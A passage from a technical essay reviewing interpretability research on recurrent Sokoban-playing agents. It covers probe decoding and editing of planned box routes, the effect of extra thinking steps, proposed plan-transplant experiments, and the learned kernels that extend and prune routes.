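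In that level, the network kept a longer plan that had a head start, even without further editing, so length did not decide which plan it chose. This makes it less likely that the agent generally drops imposed plans because it detects that they are too long. Imposed plans may often disappear because they cover only a few squares and the network connects a different route first. The result comes from a single handmade level, but it resembles what Bush and colleagues saw when they removed a wall and their agent sometimes kept a longer route that it had already completed.

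It is harder to explain why the agent avoids pushes that lock a box by contradictory information alone. An edit that calls for a harmless push also conflicts with the surrounding state, so the conflict should weaken harmless and harmful edits alike. If the agent rejects harmful edits more often than harmless ones that depart just as far from its original plan, something about the push's outcome must affect its choice.

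Even that could come from a learned rule against pushing boxes into corners. Such a rule could overrule an edited arrow using only the box's immediate surroundings, with no prediction beyond the next push. A better test would use edited pushes that look safe and make the level unsolvable only later, for example by closing a corridor that the agent still needs. Experimenters could compare these with harmless edits of the same size and vary the number of thinking steps between the edit and the move. If a longer pause led the agent to reject more of the harmful edits but no more of the harmless ones, the network would probably be using the time to work out where the push leads.

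This kind of resistance also makes the success rates harder to interpret. An edit can fail because the network doesn't use the edited activations, or because it uses them and then corrects them. The arrow-drawing agent would follow nearly every edit it could physically carry out if it had no time to redraw its route, while a good planner might reject most edits that worsen its position. So the 49.3% success rate for box directions doesn't mean that the plan controls the agent only half the time.

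Decoding the state again after each failed edit would help separate these cases. If the probe still decodes the edited direction when the agent makes a different move, the edit probably didn't affect the move. If the old direction has returned, or a new route has replaced both, the network has changed the plan before acting on it. An ordinary search program could also sort the levels by whether they can still be solved after the edited push. Bush and colleagues' Shortcut levels don't allow this comparison because both routes lead to a solution.

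## When an edit replaces thinking time

In the Shortcut levels, edits made the agent take a worse route than it would have chosen by itself. Bush and colleagues also did the reverse, editing the plan so that the agent could solve levels it normally fails. The agent can solve most of these levels without edits if it gets thinking steps first, so the experiment compares giving the agent time to change its plan with changing the plan directly, on the same levels.

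### A Cutoff level, move by move

Bush and colleagues call these Cutoff levels. They designed 25 of them and made eight copies of each by rotation and reflection, 200 in all. The design is close to that of the corridor test, except that the agent starts one square away from the first box instead of right beside it. Their corridors vary in length. The board below is of the same type, with a short corridor to save space:

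| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | wall | target | wall | wall |
| **2** | wall | far box | wall | wall |
| **3** | wall | floor | wall | wall |
| **4** | wall | floor | wall | wall |
| **5** | wall | target (entrance) | wall | wall |
| **6** | floor | near box | floor | floor |
| **7** | agent | floor | floor | floor |

In the tempting line, the agent steps right to b7 and then up, which pushes the near box onto the entrance target and earns a reward of 1. But the box now blocks the only way into the corridor. The agent can push it further up only until it meets the far box, because the agent can't push two boxes at once, so the far box never reaches its target.

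To solve the level, the agent steps up to a6 and then right to b6, pushing the near box to c6. It then moves up four times through the corridor, pushing the far box onto b1. Next it walks back out, goes round to d6, and pushes the near box left to b6 and then up onto the entrance target, completing the level on move 18. The agent must make this push last, because making it on move 2 loses the level.

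Without thinking steps, the agent solves none of the 200 levels, but with enough thinking steps it solves the vast majority. This effect is far larger than the few percentage points on ordinary levels, as the design intended. Still, it is a little odd that the agent solves none without thinking steps. In the corridor test, it solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without them, even though it started right beside the box and had only three ticks before the fatal push, compared with at least six in a Cutoff level. A mixed set of corridors should include some levels that the agent solves unaided, unless nearly all of the corridors are long or the researchers kept only designs that it failed.

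### Three ways to supply the missing piece

As in the Shortcut levels, Bush and colleagues add probe vectors to the cell state in one layer. Here they repeat the addition at every tick until the agent moves the near box. On the board above, the three edits would be:

| Edit | Vectors added | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-only | agent direction "up" at b5 | the agent will step up into the corridor |
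| Box-only | box direction "right" at b6 | the near box will next go right |
| Agent-and-box | both | both |

The agent-only edit replaces the last result of the backward growth seen in the corridor test. The network still has to compute what this implies for the near box. The box-only edit skips that step and supplies the right push. This edit has to stop once the box has moved, because the agent must later push the same box up from the same square.

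None of the three edits uses the vector for "never", so the imaginary-wall objection to the Shortcut results doesn't apply here. The edits leave the tempting push as available as before.

The agent-only edit is more interesting because the mark at b5 doesn't specify the first push. An agent that only followed arrows could push the near box up to b5, then step onto b5 itself, pushing the box further into the corridor. That would satisfy the mark but lose the level. To solve the level, the network has to treat a planned step onto b5 as a reason not to put a box there.

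Agent-only edits made in the right layer succeed in many levels. Bush and colleagues conclude that edits can have an effect comparable to extra computation, and the agent benefits without any thinking steps. It still computes for its usual three ticks before each move, so an edit shortens the computation but does not eliminate it.

The agent-only edit succeeds even though it supplies only the final arrow, without the path along the corridor that would normally lead to it. If that arrow is enough, the choice of push probably depends on a local check around the entrance, like the rule against pushing boxes onto marked squares that could explain the corridor test. The agent would then spend most of its thinking time bringing the arrow to the entrance.

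This result also complicates the idea that the network plans box routes first and then fits the agent's path to them. In a Cutoff level, changing the agent's path changes where a box goes. Edits to the agent's path rarely worked on ordinary levels in the FAR.AI agent, possibly because the box plan restored the old direction. At b5 there is no planned push to restore, because the tempting plan doesn't take the agent onto that square, so the added arrow conflicts with less of the existing plan.

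### Random vectors and hidden delays

Bush and colleagues made each edit with five trained probes and five random ones, at a range of strengths. The random probes are especially important here because the agent fails every level without help. A disturbance therefore can't make the score worse, and any disturbance that happens to prevent the first bad push will look like a success.

A disturbance could also help by giving the network extra thinking time, which the edit is meant to replace. Suppose a vector makes the agent wander for three steps before it touches the near box. The network then runs nine more ticks, as many as it gets from three thinking steps. In the corridor test, three thinking steps were often enough even for the longest corridors. The agent would solve the level because it had more time to think, but the experimenter would mistakenly credit the vector.

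Random vectors show how often a general disturbance makes the agent hesitate. Trained vectors could still cause more hesitation than random ones, for example if an arrow into the corridor conflicts with the tempting plan and the agent wavers between the two. Bush and colleagues count an edit as successful if the agent solves the level, however long it takes to make the first push.

The number of moves before that push would show whether the edit replaced thinking time. On the board above, the correct push and the wrong one both come on move 2. An edited agent that pushes the near box right on move 2 has had no more time than the agent that fails, so the edit must have replaced the thinking. If successful agents usually push several moves later, the edit may only have given them more time to think.

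### Why the layer matters

At layer 2, agent-only edits with trained vectors are highly successful, but box-only edits do no better than random ones. At layer 3, box-only edits are much more successful than agent-only edits.

Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network detects conflicts between plans at layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3. When the arrow into the corridor is present at layer 2, the network would detect that the tempting push blocks the agent's path, and drop the push. An arrow added at layer 3 would not be included in this check. They suggest that box-only edits work at layer 3 because the network updates its box routes there.

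The conjecture fits the pattern, but the feedback from layer 3 to the earlier layers complicates it. The edit is present at every tick until the near box moves, so an arrow added at layer 3 should have several chances to reach the check before the first push. If it doesn't, the network presumably recomputes the agent's path in the earlier layers instead of relying on what layer 3 held one tick earlier.

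Box-only edits at layer 2 failed in the Cutoff levels, but box directions in that layer do have some influence, because edits to them usually redirected the box in the Box-Shortcut levels. Those edits also marked the short route as "never", however. In a Cutoff level nothing suppresses the tempting route, which is only one push long and ends in a reward, so a single opposing arrow may be too weak.

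It is also unclear whether the layers of another trained network would have the same roles. Of the 20 channels that Taufeeque and colleagues labelled as holding planned box moves in the FAR.AI network, 16 are in the first two layers and four are in the third. All eight channels for the agent's next action are in the third layer. The number of channels in a layer doesn't measure its influence, but these counts don't particularly support the idea that box routes change mainly at layer 3.

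An experimenter could test the conjecture fairly directly by decoding the near box's planned direction from every layer at each tick after an agent-only edit at layer 2. If the network detects the conflict between layers 2 and 3, the direction should change first in layer 3, and in the earlier layers only after the feedback has reached them.

### What a successful edit leaves open

The explanation that the Cutoff experiment supports is a chain with three links:

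$$\text{thinking steps} \;\rightarrow\; \text{plan state} \;\rightarrow\; \text{moves}$$

Here the plan state means the part of the recurrent state that stores planned moves. The corridor test supports the first link, since the decoded plan changes during a pause. The edits support the second link, since changing the plan changes the moves. It is tempting to join the two and conclude that thinking steps help *because* they change the plan. This is probably right for the Cutoff levels, but it doesn't follow from the two links alone, because there may be another path:

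$$\text{thinking steps} \;\rightarrow\; \text{rest of the state} \;\rightarrow\; \text{moves}$$

For example, suppose a pause both completes the path through the corridor and makes the network less likely to push any box early on, whatever the plan. Either change would prevent the fatal push. Adding the arrow by hand would also prevent it, as in the experiment, but so would a pause in which the path never grew. The edit would show that a changed plan is *sufficient* for the benefit, but not that it is *necessary* or that it accounts for the benefit in a normal run.

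Some notation from mediation analysis, the statistical study of how an effect passes through intermediate steps, makes the gap precise. Let $Y(n, P_m)$ be the share of levels solved when the network gets $n$ thinking steps but has the plan state that it would normally have after $m$ of them. The whole benefit of six thinking steps is

$$Y(6, P_6) - Y(0, P_0),$$

which is 4.7 percentage points for the FAR.AI agent on medium levels. The Cutoff experiment measures something else, namely

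$$Y(0, P^*) - Y(0, P_0),$$

where $P^*$ is a plan state that the experimenter has made up. Thinking might never produce $P^*$. The agent-only edit, with its isolated arrow, probably creates a state that differs from anything the network reaches during a pause. To find out how much of the benefit passes through the plan, an experimenter needs the two mixed quantities, $Y(0, P_6)$ and $Y(6, P_0)$.

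### Copying the plan or holding it still

To measure $Y(0, P_6)$ with a transplant, the experimenter would give the agent six thinking steps on a level, save its state, and copy the plan part of that state into a run on the same level with no thinking steps. Sokoban is well suited to this because the board doesn't change during a pause, so the two runs are in the same position and differ only in the network's state.

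Copying only the plan part of the recurrent state would test whether that part is enough by itself to replace the pause. Copying the entire state would be pointless because the pause changes nothing else, so a network that receives all of it must play as if it had paused, apart from any randomness in how it picks moves.

The FAR.AI network is the better subject because Taufeeque and colleagues have sorted its 96 hidden channels into 59 that hold planned paths and 37 that don't. An experimenter could copy only the 59 from a run with thinking steps into a run without them, then copy only the 37. The medium validation set contains about 3,400 levels that this agent solves only with six thinking steps and about 1,100 that it solves only without them. If thinking time has its effect through the plan, copying the 59 channels should make the agent solve levels in the first group and fail levels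 in the second. A general improvement in the agent's play would not explain those failures. Plans copied from unrelated levels should not reliably produce either result.

Blocking would measure $Y(6, P_0)$. The network gets its six thinking steps, but the experimenter holds the path channels at the values they had after the first three ticks while the other channels keep updating. The experimenter releases the path channels once the agent has chosen its first move. The path channels must be held in all three layers at once, since the network stores planned moves in each layer and a layer left free could restore the plan in the others.

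If only the hidden state is held fixed, a near copy of the plan could keep developing in the cell state, which Taufeeque and colleagues report looks very similar to the hidden state. The effect may be small. The forget gate controls how much of the old cell state survives, and replacing it with its average reduced performance by only 2.7%. Holding the matching cell-state channels fixed as well would avoid the problem.

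Unlike the transplant, blocking may also keep the other 37 channels from working normally, because they take input from the path channels that blocking holds fixed. A second version avoids this by letting the whole network run freely during the pause and resetting the path channels just before the first move. If the pause still helps with the reset but not with blocking, the plan had to develop during the pause, but by the end the other channels contained enough information to act on it or rebuild it.

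No published study of DRC agents in Sokoban appears to have run either test. Taufeeque and colleagues came closest to a transplant when they started the network with two partly drawn routes in its hidden state. But they drew the routes by hand on one level, and they measured which route the network kept, not whether it needed less time to think. They came closest to blocking when they erased the path channels' memory, but this harms play throughout a level, so it doesn't isolate the pause.

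The two tests are worth running together, because either one alone would be ambiguous:

| Copying the plan into a run without thinking | Holding the plan still during thinking | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| gives the full benefit | removes the benefit | Thinking helps through the plan |
| gives the full benefit | leaves the benefit | The plan is enough, but thinking also helps in another way that is enough by itself |
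| gives no benefit | removes the benefit | The plan is needed, but works only together with other changes |
| gives no benefit | leaves the benefit | Thinking helps through something else |

The Cutoff results make the last row unlikely for corridor levels but don't rule it out, because $P^*$ isn't $P_6$. They are compatible with both of the first two rows and don't help to choose between them. Real results would probably fall between the rows. For example, if a transplant raised the FAR.AI agent's success on medium levels from 76.6% to 79%, the plan alone would account for about half of the benefit of extra thinking time.

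### From Cutoff levels to ordinary ones

Even a perfect result on Cutoff levels might not carry over to ordinary play. In a Cutoff level, a single push determines whether the agent can solve the level, that push comes almost immediately, and the experimenter knows in advance which arrow is missing. In an ordinary level, the agent may be able to go wrong in several places, and it usually has more time before it reaches any of them.

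Taufeeque and colleagues found some resemblance between the two. On medium levels that the agent solves only with six thinking steps, the agent without those steps puts its first box on a target about four steps too early, much like the agent that blocks the corridor. Taufeeque and colleagues are "moderately confident" that thinking helps by giving the plan time to develop a less short-sighted solution, so that the agent doesn't accidentally make the level unsolvable.

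But they also point out that even without a pause, the first box reaches its target after more than six steps, averaged over all levels. By then the network has run at least as many ticks as six thinking steps would add. They take this as a sign that the extra time also leads to a more complete solution and doesn't only prevent an early blunder. This is suggestive at best, since the agent may make its first irreversible push well before any box reaches a target.

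We would also expect the delay of about four steps if thinking made the network less likely to push in general, so timing alone can't show whether thinking improved the plan.

The Cutoff experiment could be repeated on the 3,400 or so levels where thinking makes the difference. Each level's runs with and without thinking steps would be compared to find the first push where they diverge, and that one push would be written into the plan of the agent that hasn't paused. Edits to single box directions produced the intended move only about half the time on difficult levels, so the analysis would be limited to levels where the agent makes the push. If it then solves most of them, it had lacked only a single early decision, as in the corridor. If it makes the right push and still fails later, the pause must have supplied more than that push, either a longer stretch of plan or something outside the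 plan. Copying the whole plan state would show which.

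## Whether the two kinds of evidence appear together

If extra thinking time helps because it improves a stored plan, an agent that has not yet learned to store plans should not benefit from it. Researchers can check this without editing anything, by comparing one agent at different stages of training or agents with different architectures. Finding that agents which store plans also benefit from extra time would be weaker evidence than a successful plan transplant, because two abilities can appear together without either causing the other. Finding one ability without the other can be more informative, because it rules out a fixed link between them.

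### During training

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint of their DRC(3,3) agent every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. For each checkpoint, they trained new one-square probes on 1,000 episodes and tested them on another 500. They had to retrain the probes because the labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, which changes as it learns. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each checkpoint could solve with five thinking steps but not without them.

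Most of the rise in probe scores came early in training. In all three layers, checkpoints with higher scores also tended to gain more solved levels from a pause to think. Bush and colleagues call the correlation strong and conclude that the agent doesn't reliably benefit from thinking until its plan representations are well enough formed.

Almost everything about an agent improves during its first 50 million steps, so its ordinary success rate would probably correlate with the thinking-time effect too. The fifty checkpoints also come from a single training run, so they aren't independent observations.

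Both measures can rise with general skill even if planning plays no part. An agent that barely knows the game moves erratically, so its moves are hard to predict whatever its state contains. The count of extra levels has a similar problem if it ignores levels that the agent solves only without the pause, as the paper's appendix describes. Suppose an agent solves a share $p$ of levels, and a pause randomly reshuffles which ones it solves without changing that share. The share of newly solved levels is then $p(1-p)$, which is 9% when the agent solves 10% of the levels and 24% when it solves 40%. Real pauses reshuffle far fewer levels, but the count would still grow as a weak agent improved. Subtracting the levels that the agent solves only without the pause would fix this.

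Bush and colleagues also compared the extra levels with plan refinement, which they measured as the rise in F1 between the first and fifteenth ticks of the pause. Checkpoints with more refinement gained more levels. This comparison is closer to the hypothesis because it relates the benefit of a pause to how much the plan improves during it. But refinement also appears early in training, so the same general improvement could explain the correlation.

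A better comparison would use checkpoints from several training runs that solve the same share of levels without extra thinking time. If the checkpoints with more refinement still gained more from that time, general skill could not be the reason. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels in four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random seeds, which could be used for a small version of this test.

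The correlation may also fail to hold later in training. Bush's probes scored somewhat higher at the end than after 50 million steps, so the decoded plan was still getting more accurate. In the FAR.AI agent, the thinking-time effect on medium levels shrank slowly over the later part of training. If the two agents develop similarly, the plan keeps improving while the benefit of extra thinking time declines.

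### A plan in a network without memory

The clearest mismatch is in the ResNet, which has no memory between steps and so can't use thinking steps or benefit from pacing. The two groups trained quite different ResNets. FAR.AI's has nine blocks (short stacks of convolutional layers whose outputs are added to a running total), while Bush's has 24 simpler ones.

Taufeeque and colleagues decoded future box moves from their ResNet with an F1 of 84.5%, and their probe correctly predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. The F1 isn't strictly comparable with the DRC's 86.4%, because the ResNet probe had 1,024 inputs per square, compared with 192 for the DRC probe, and they tested it on medium rather than hard levels. Still, the ResNet contains a lot of information about distant pushes.

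This plan forms across layers instead of over time. Its accuracy did not improve during an episode, but probes on single layers became more accurate over the first four layers, reaching an F1 of 63.9%. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that different layers compute different parts of the plan, which would explain why a probe on all the layers is much more accurate.

In Bush's ResNet, probe scores for box directions rose until about the tenth block, and those for agent directions until about the sixteenth, after which both fell. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network works out the box routes first and then the agent's own path. They drew the decoded box arrows for the first ten blocks in four levels. In one level, the early arrows led two boxes to the same target, and later arrows sent one of them elsewhere. The DRC made a similar change over several ticks. The plan was complete by the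 tenth block in two of the four levels.

The ResNet's 24 blocks contain 48 convolutions in sequence. DRC(3,3) applies nine recurrent layers per step, so it needs four thinking steps and its ordinary first step to apply 45 layers. The two kinds of layer aren't equivalent, but the comparison suggests that a ResNet might not need thinking steps because its single pass already includes much of the sequential computation that a DRC gets from them.

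The DRC, by contrast, depends on carrying its plan from one step to the next. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the longer-term memory of selected channels in the FAR.AI agent, while letting the agent recompute those channels' values from the previous observation. Erasing the 59 path channels this way cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The number of channels explains only part of the difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%.

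Bush and colleagues also edited their ResNet in the Shortcut levels, using probe vectors at four times their normal strength. Edits at the first block were very successful for both the agent's path and box routes, although the probes were more accurate at later blocks. The researchers suggest that the network forms an initial plan at the first block and then refines it.

A less favourable explanation is that the probe has to rely mainly on local features such as walls. After so few convolutions, the activations at a square can depend only on nearby squares, so they can't yet contain a route chosen because of a distant target. This makes the imaginary-wall objection to the DRC edits even stronger here. Successful edits at later blocks are better evidence of an editable plan, and in those blocks the agent's path was easier to redirect than the box routes.

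An edit to a ResNet also disappears at the next step. It can affect later moves only by changing the current move, and therefore the board that the network receives next. To make the agent follow a whole route, Bush and colleagues had to keep repeating the edit. In slides about the work, they call the ResNet evidence preliminary, which seems right.

A network can have a plan that researchers can decode and edit without performing better when given extra thinking time. Improvement with extra time may be a sign of planning, but a lack of improvement isn't evidence against planning if the network has no way to use that time.

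Decoding alone is less conclusive. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a predictor to guess the next five moves of several Sokoban agents. Access to hidden activations moderately improved its guesses for a DRC, and also for a convolutional agent that they class as non-planning. They suggest that the activations may store plans, or may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. Their predictor included a three-layer transformer, so it could compute much more of the prediction itself than a linear probe could. Bush's ResNet makes it less safe to assume that a feedforward agent doesn't plan, but only because the edits also steered it.

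### Recurrent networks of other shapes

The two groups also studied smaller or differently arranged DRC networks. The table adds the two ResNets for comparison:

| Network | Extra medium levels solved with thinking | Decoding of box moves | Edits in Shortcut levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(9,1), Bush | 5.3% | reliable only in layers 6 to 8 | successful, for boxes much more at layer 6 than at layer 8 |
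| DRC(1,9), Bush | 0.8% | reliable | successful, more for the agent than for boxes |
| DRC(1,1), Taufeeque | some gain | F1 of 72.3% | none reported |
| ResNet, 24 blocks, Bush | impossible | best near block 10 | very successful at block 1 |
| ResNet, 9 blocks, Taufeeque | impossible | F1 of 84.5% | none reported |

DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) are the most useful pair to compare, because they had equal training and apply the same number of layers per move. In both, the decoded plan predicts the agent's behaviour better after more thinking steps, and editing the plan redirects the agent. But DRC(9,1) benefits far more from extra thinking time.

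The gain of 0.8% for DRC(1,9) may not differ from zero. In the FAR.AI agent, a pause changed the outcome of about 9.1% of medium levels in one direction or the other. If the same share applied here, and the test used 1,000 levels as in Bush's other experiments, the standard error of the net gain would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.091}{1000}} \approx 0.0095,$$

or about one percentage point. So DRC(1,9) may get no benefit from a pause, even though its F1 rises during one. This supports the earlier caution that a rise in F1 can mean that a plan is settling rather than improving.

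The difference could arise because DRC(1,9) runs nine ticks before its first move, while DRC(9,1) runs only one. Bush and colleagues found that DRC(9,1) takes more steps of play to arrive at its plans than the other two shapes they studied, so it has more planning left to do during a pause. DRC(1,9) may have nearly finished its plan before it moves, and more of the same computation may not fix the mistakes that remain. It is the weaker player, solving 84.9% of unseen unfiltered levels compared with 94.2% for DRC(9,1).

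If this is right, the size of the thinking-time effect depends on how unfinished the plan is when the agent has to act, and on how many of the agent's failures more computation can fix. It doesn't measure how good the plan is, since a network that always finished an excellent plan before its first move would gain nothing from a pause. Counting the boxes with a complete route to a target just before the first move would test this explanation.

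DRC(1,1) has a weaker plan than DRC(3,3) but still benefits from extra thinking time. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe of DRC(1,1) predicts imminent box moves well but predicts distant ones less well than the DRC(3,3) probe does. The agent's plan grows longer and more accurate during thinking steps, and the agent paces at the start of levels. Extra thinking time removes just over 60% of its early cycles, compared with about 75% for DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that more of DRC(1,1)'s cycles are accidental.

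But DRC(1,1) computes much less in each thinking step than DRC(3,3). A pause of the same length therefore does less to complete its plan, and some of the remaining cycles may occur because the plan is still unfinished. Longer pauses could distinguish the two explanations, since accidental cycles should persist however long the network computes.

Edits don't always work best in the layer where probes are most accurate. In DRC(9,1), box probes are slightly more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but box edits work much better at layer 6. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network represents its box plans in layers 6 to 8 but changes them only at layer 6. Information can remain easy to decode after the network has finished using it, so editing it may come too late. But edits don't always work better in earlier layers, since in DRC(3,3) the box edits worked best in the last layer.

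### Could thinking help without a decodable plan?

No agent in these studies clearly shows the reverse, a thinking-time effect without a decodable plan. The two later groups found information about future moves in every DRC network that they gave extra thinking time and also probed. But the sample is narrow, because all of these networks have a board-shaped state and learned the same game in much the same way. Guez and colleagues, who first measured the effect, did not probe their networks.

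Such an agent is possible in principle. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) models thinking as a way for an agent to change its internal state so that it chooses better actions. In this model, thinking emerges only if the agent's initial policy already contains better sub-policies, or ways of behaving, that thinking can trigger. A pause could help a Sokoban agent in this way by switching it from a greedy habit to a more cautious one, even if the agent stored no route.

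Proving that an agent has no plan would be harder than finding one, because a probe can miss information that is there. One example is Othello-GPT, a language model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes how researchers recovered over 98% of the board from its activations with a small nonlinear probe. Linear probes also succeeded once researchers labelled pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

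The choice of layer matters too. Probing only the first five layers of DRC(9,1) would reveal little sign of a plan, and probing the FAR.AI ResNet one layer at a time would miss much of what its layers contain together. A failed linear probe therefore shows only that a particular label isn't linearly readable at the place tested. The failure would be more informative if nonlinear probes, probes for other labels and probes of all layers together also failed. A behavioural test such as the corridor levels would also help interpret it, since an agent that merely became more cautious would have no obvious reason to need longer pauses for longer corridors.

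Bush and colleagues ran into the labelling problem when they trained a DRC(3,3) agent on Mini PacMan, where it collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. The agent-direction label from Sokoban gave little evidence of a plan. After some experimentation, they found that probes could predict the agent's movements if the label covered only the next 16 steps. They suggest that this agent plans towards a nearby goal, such as a pill that lets it eat ghosts, and often changes large parts of its path.

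A one-square probe could predict which squares the agent would cross, but predicting its direction worked much better with a 3×3 patch. Bush and colleagues are unsure whether the network stores only the locations or spreads the directions over neighbouring squares.

They report no edits and no thinking-time test for this agent, so we don't know whether the decoded path affects its actions or whether a pause would help it. A fair thinking-time test would have to freeze the whole game while the network computed, because the ghosts would keep moving if only the agent were forced to stand still, as in Sokoban.

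## How the network builds its plan, and whether this is search

Probes can track a route as it grows across the board, but they don't show what makes it grow. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the cause in the FAR.AI agent's weights and worked out much of how the agent turns a picture of the board into planned pushes. They released the work in June 2025 as *Interpreting learned search* and presented a revised version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. The revision describes much the same process, but its title no longer includes the word "search".

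### The channels that hold the plan

The network has 96 hidden channels, and each holds one number for every square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected them all and sorted them by hand:

| Group | Channels | What activation at a square stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | a box will leave the square in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | the agent will leave the square in one particular direction |
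| Combined path | 29 | a planned move in any of several directions |
| Next action | 8 | the move the agent is about to make |
| Entity | 8 | a target, or sometimes a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | unclear |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels. Some of these channels mark a move with a strongly negative number instead of a positive one, but the explanation below treats all marks as positive.

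To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from the board and future moves. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations, compared with 0.21 for predictions from the board alone. For the channels without a label, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.16. So the unlabelled channels also contain some information about future moves, although the researchers don't count them as part of the plan.

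The network needs both short-term and long-term path channels when two boxes will cross the same square. Suppose one box will go right from a square in three steps, and another will go down from it fifteen steps later. A short-term "right" channel and a long-term "down" channel can both be active at that square. Once the first box has passed, "down" is the next move from the square, and the short-term "down" channels become active too. The researchers traced this transfer mainly to the gate $j$, which helps control what enters a layer's memory.

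The network turns its box plan into the agent's moves in a few steps. Agent channels copy the planned pushes and add the walks between them. Next-action channels then pick out the move planned for the agent's current square, and some of these channels repeat that move across the whole board, where the output layers can read it.

### One box and two equally good routes

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box stands on open floor and its target is several squares down and several squares to the right. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, and the two routes are equally long. The researchers followed the "down" and "right" channels tick by tick.

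The encoder produces the first pieces of each route. It has no nonlinear steps, so the researchers could combine its weights with those of a gate into a single 9×9 filter, which reaches four squares in every direction. The filters for "down" activate squares below a box and above a target, and those for "right" activate squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target. Each route therefore starts with a piece at both ends, and both routes are visible by the second tick.

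The recurrent weights then lengthen the pieces. Write $R(x,y)$ and $D(x,y)$ for the "right" and "down" activations at column $x$ and row $y$, with rows numbered from the top. Leaving out the gates, one pass through a layer adds roughly

$$\Delta R(x,y) = a\,R(x-1,y) + b\,R(x+1,y)$$

to the "right" channel. The term with $a$ extends a route forwards: if a box will go right from the square on the left, it will arrive here and can keep going. The term with $b$ extends a route backwards: if a box has to go right from the square on the right, it could have come from here.

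Other weights let a route turn a corner. The "down" channel receives roughly

$$\Delta D(x,y) = c\,R(x-1,y) + c'\,R(x,y+1).$$

With $c$, a box that arrives from the left turns down. With $c'$, a box that has to go right from the square below could have reached that square by moving down from this one. Taufeeque and colleagues call all of these weights plan extension kernels. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it.

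The kernels reflect the rule that each push moves a box one square. The researchers describe them as part of a learned transition model, meaning a model of which position each action leads to. They do seem to be only part of one, because the agent has to walk round to another side of a box before the box can turn, and a 3×3 filter can't detect whether there is a way round.

Extension alone would carry a route past the target and into obstacles. The encoder and the channels that mark fixed features, such as targets, prevent this by adding negative amounts at those squares. In one example, the "right" route extends onto the squares of the box and the target, and the negative amounts cancel the extension there.

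By now, both "down" and "right" are active on the box's own square, and the agent can't push the box both ways. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, while each direction reinforces itself. The researchers call this winner-takes-all. At the end of training, the average weights are about 0.5 from a direction to itself and −0.2 to its rivals. A simplified version of the competition, with $d$ for "down" and $r$ for "right", is

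$$d_{\text{new}} = 0.5\,d - 0.2\,r, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = 0.5\,r - 0.2\,d.$$

If $d$ starts at 0.52 and $r$ at 0.48, the share of "down" in the total rises from 52% to 55%, 61% and 75% over three updates, and $r$ falls below zero on the fourth, so a tiny lead is enough to decide the result. Both numbers also shrink in this version, but in the network other inputs keep supplying activation.

In the real level, the network chooses "down" because "down" reinforces itself slightly more strongly than "right" does. The choice is settled by the sixth tick, although the routes continue to extend until the eighth. Setting the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero left both routes active. This test isolates the effect of those weights, but it is reported for only one handmade level.

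Long-term channels are not part of the competition. If they were, and two boxes had to cross the same square, the plan for the first box could erase the plan for the second.

### When a route runs into a wall

The kernels that extend a route can also shorten it. Suppose a route going right reaches a wall, which makes the "right" channel negative at that end. The term $b\,R(x+1,y)$ is then negative and lowers the activation on the square before the wall. If that activation becomes negative too, it lowers the one before it, and so on back along the route. When this reaches a square from which another direction is still open, a new branch can grow from there. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a form of backtracking.

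One test used a 20×20 level with a route that looks promising but ends at a wall. Replacing the negative activations with positive ones of the same size made the network keep trying to connect the route through the wall.

They then searched 512 levels for similar events, in which a planned move lost more than half of its activation in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Changing the sign of the negative square prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest that the short-term figure is lower because negative activations in those channels also come from winner-takes-all and from heuristics that prevent deadlocks, which are positions where a box can no longer reach any target.

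One weakness of the test is that changing the sign both removes a signal that weakens the neighbouring square and adds one that supports it. A positive number next to a planned move would help keep the move active through the extension kernels, even if something other than the negative activation had been weakening it. Setting the negative activation to zero would separate the two effects. The result on the 20×20 level has the same problem, though it is still hard to explain why the network would plan a route through a wall unless the negative activations normally prevent it.

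### Erasing, cutting and strengthening

In the broadest test, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the channels' memory. Erasing it in 37 of the 59 path channels did about four times as much harm as erasing it in the 37 other channels, so the network keeps most of its useful memory in the path channels. Erasing it in all 59 lowered the success rate by 57.6%. If that drop is relative to the original rate, as the researchers' wording suggests, the agent still solves about a third of medium levels, presumably because it can redraw many of the simpler routes at every step.

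This experiment tests what the channels store, but it doesn't test how their contents get there. The evidence for the extension kernels comes partly from the weights, which are less tidy than the description above suggests. The pattern of large weights ahead and behind is clear when the researchers average over many kernels. Many of the individual kernels that connect box-down channels to each other also show it, but most do not. Perhaps the kernels without the pattern cancel out or do other jobs as well. The averages look similar in the team's four other DRC(3,3) networks, and most of those networks also have the winner-takes-all pattern.

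Strengthening the weights gives more direct evidence. The network's activations fade as a route gets longer, and on large boards it can't extend a route beyond about 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining. This raised the size limit for zig-zag levels the agent could solve from 15×15 to 25×25. The agent also solved a 40×40 version of the level with the tempting wrong route, which it had previously solved only at 20×20. The usual output layers accept only one board size, so a small linear readout replaced them on these large boards.

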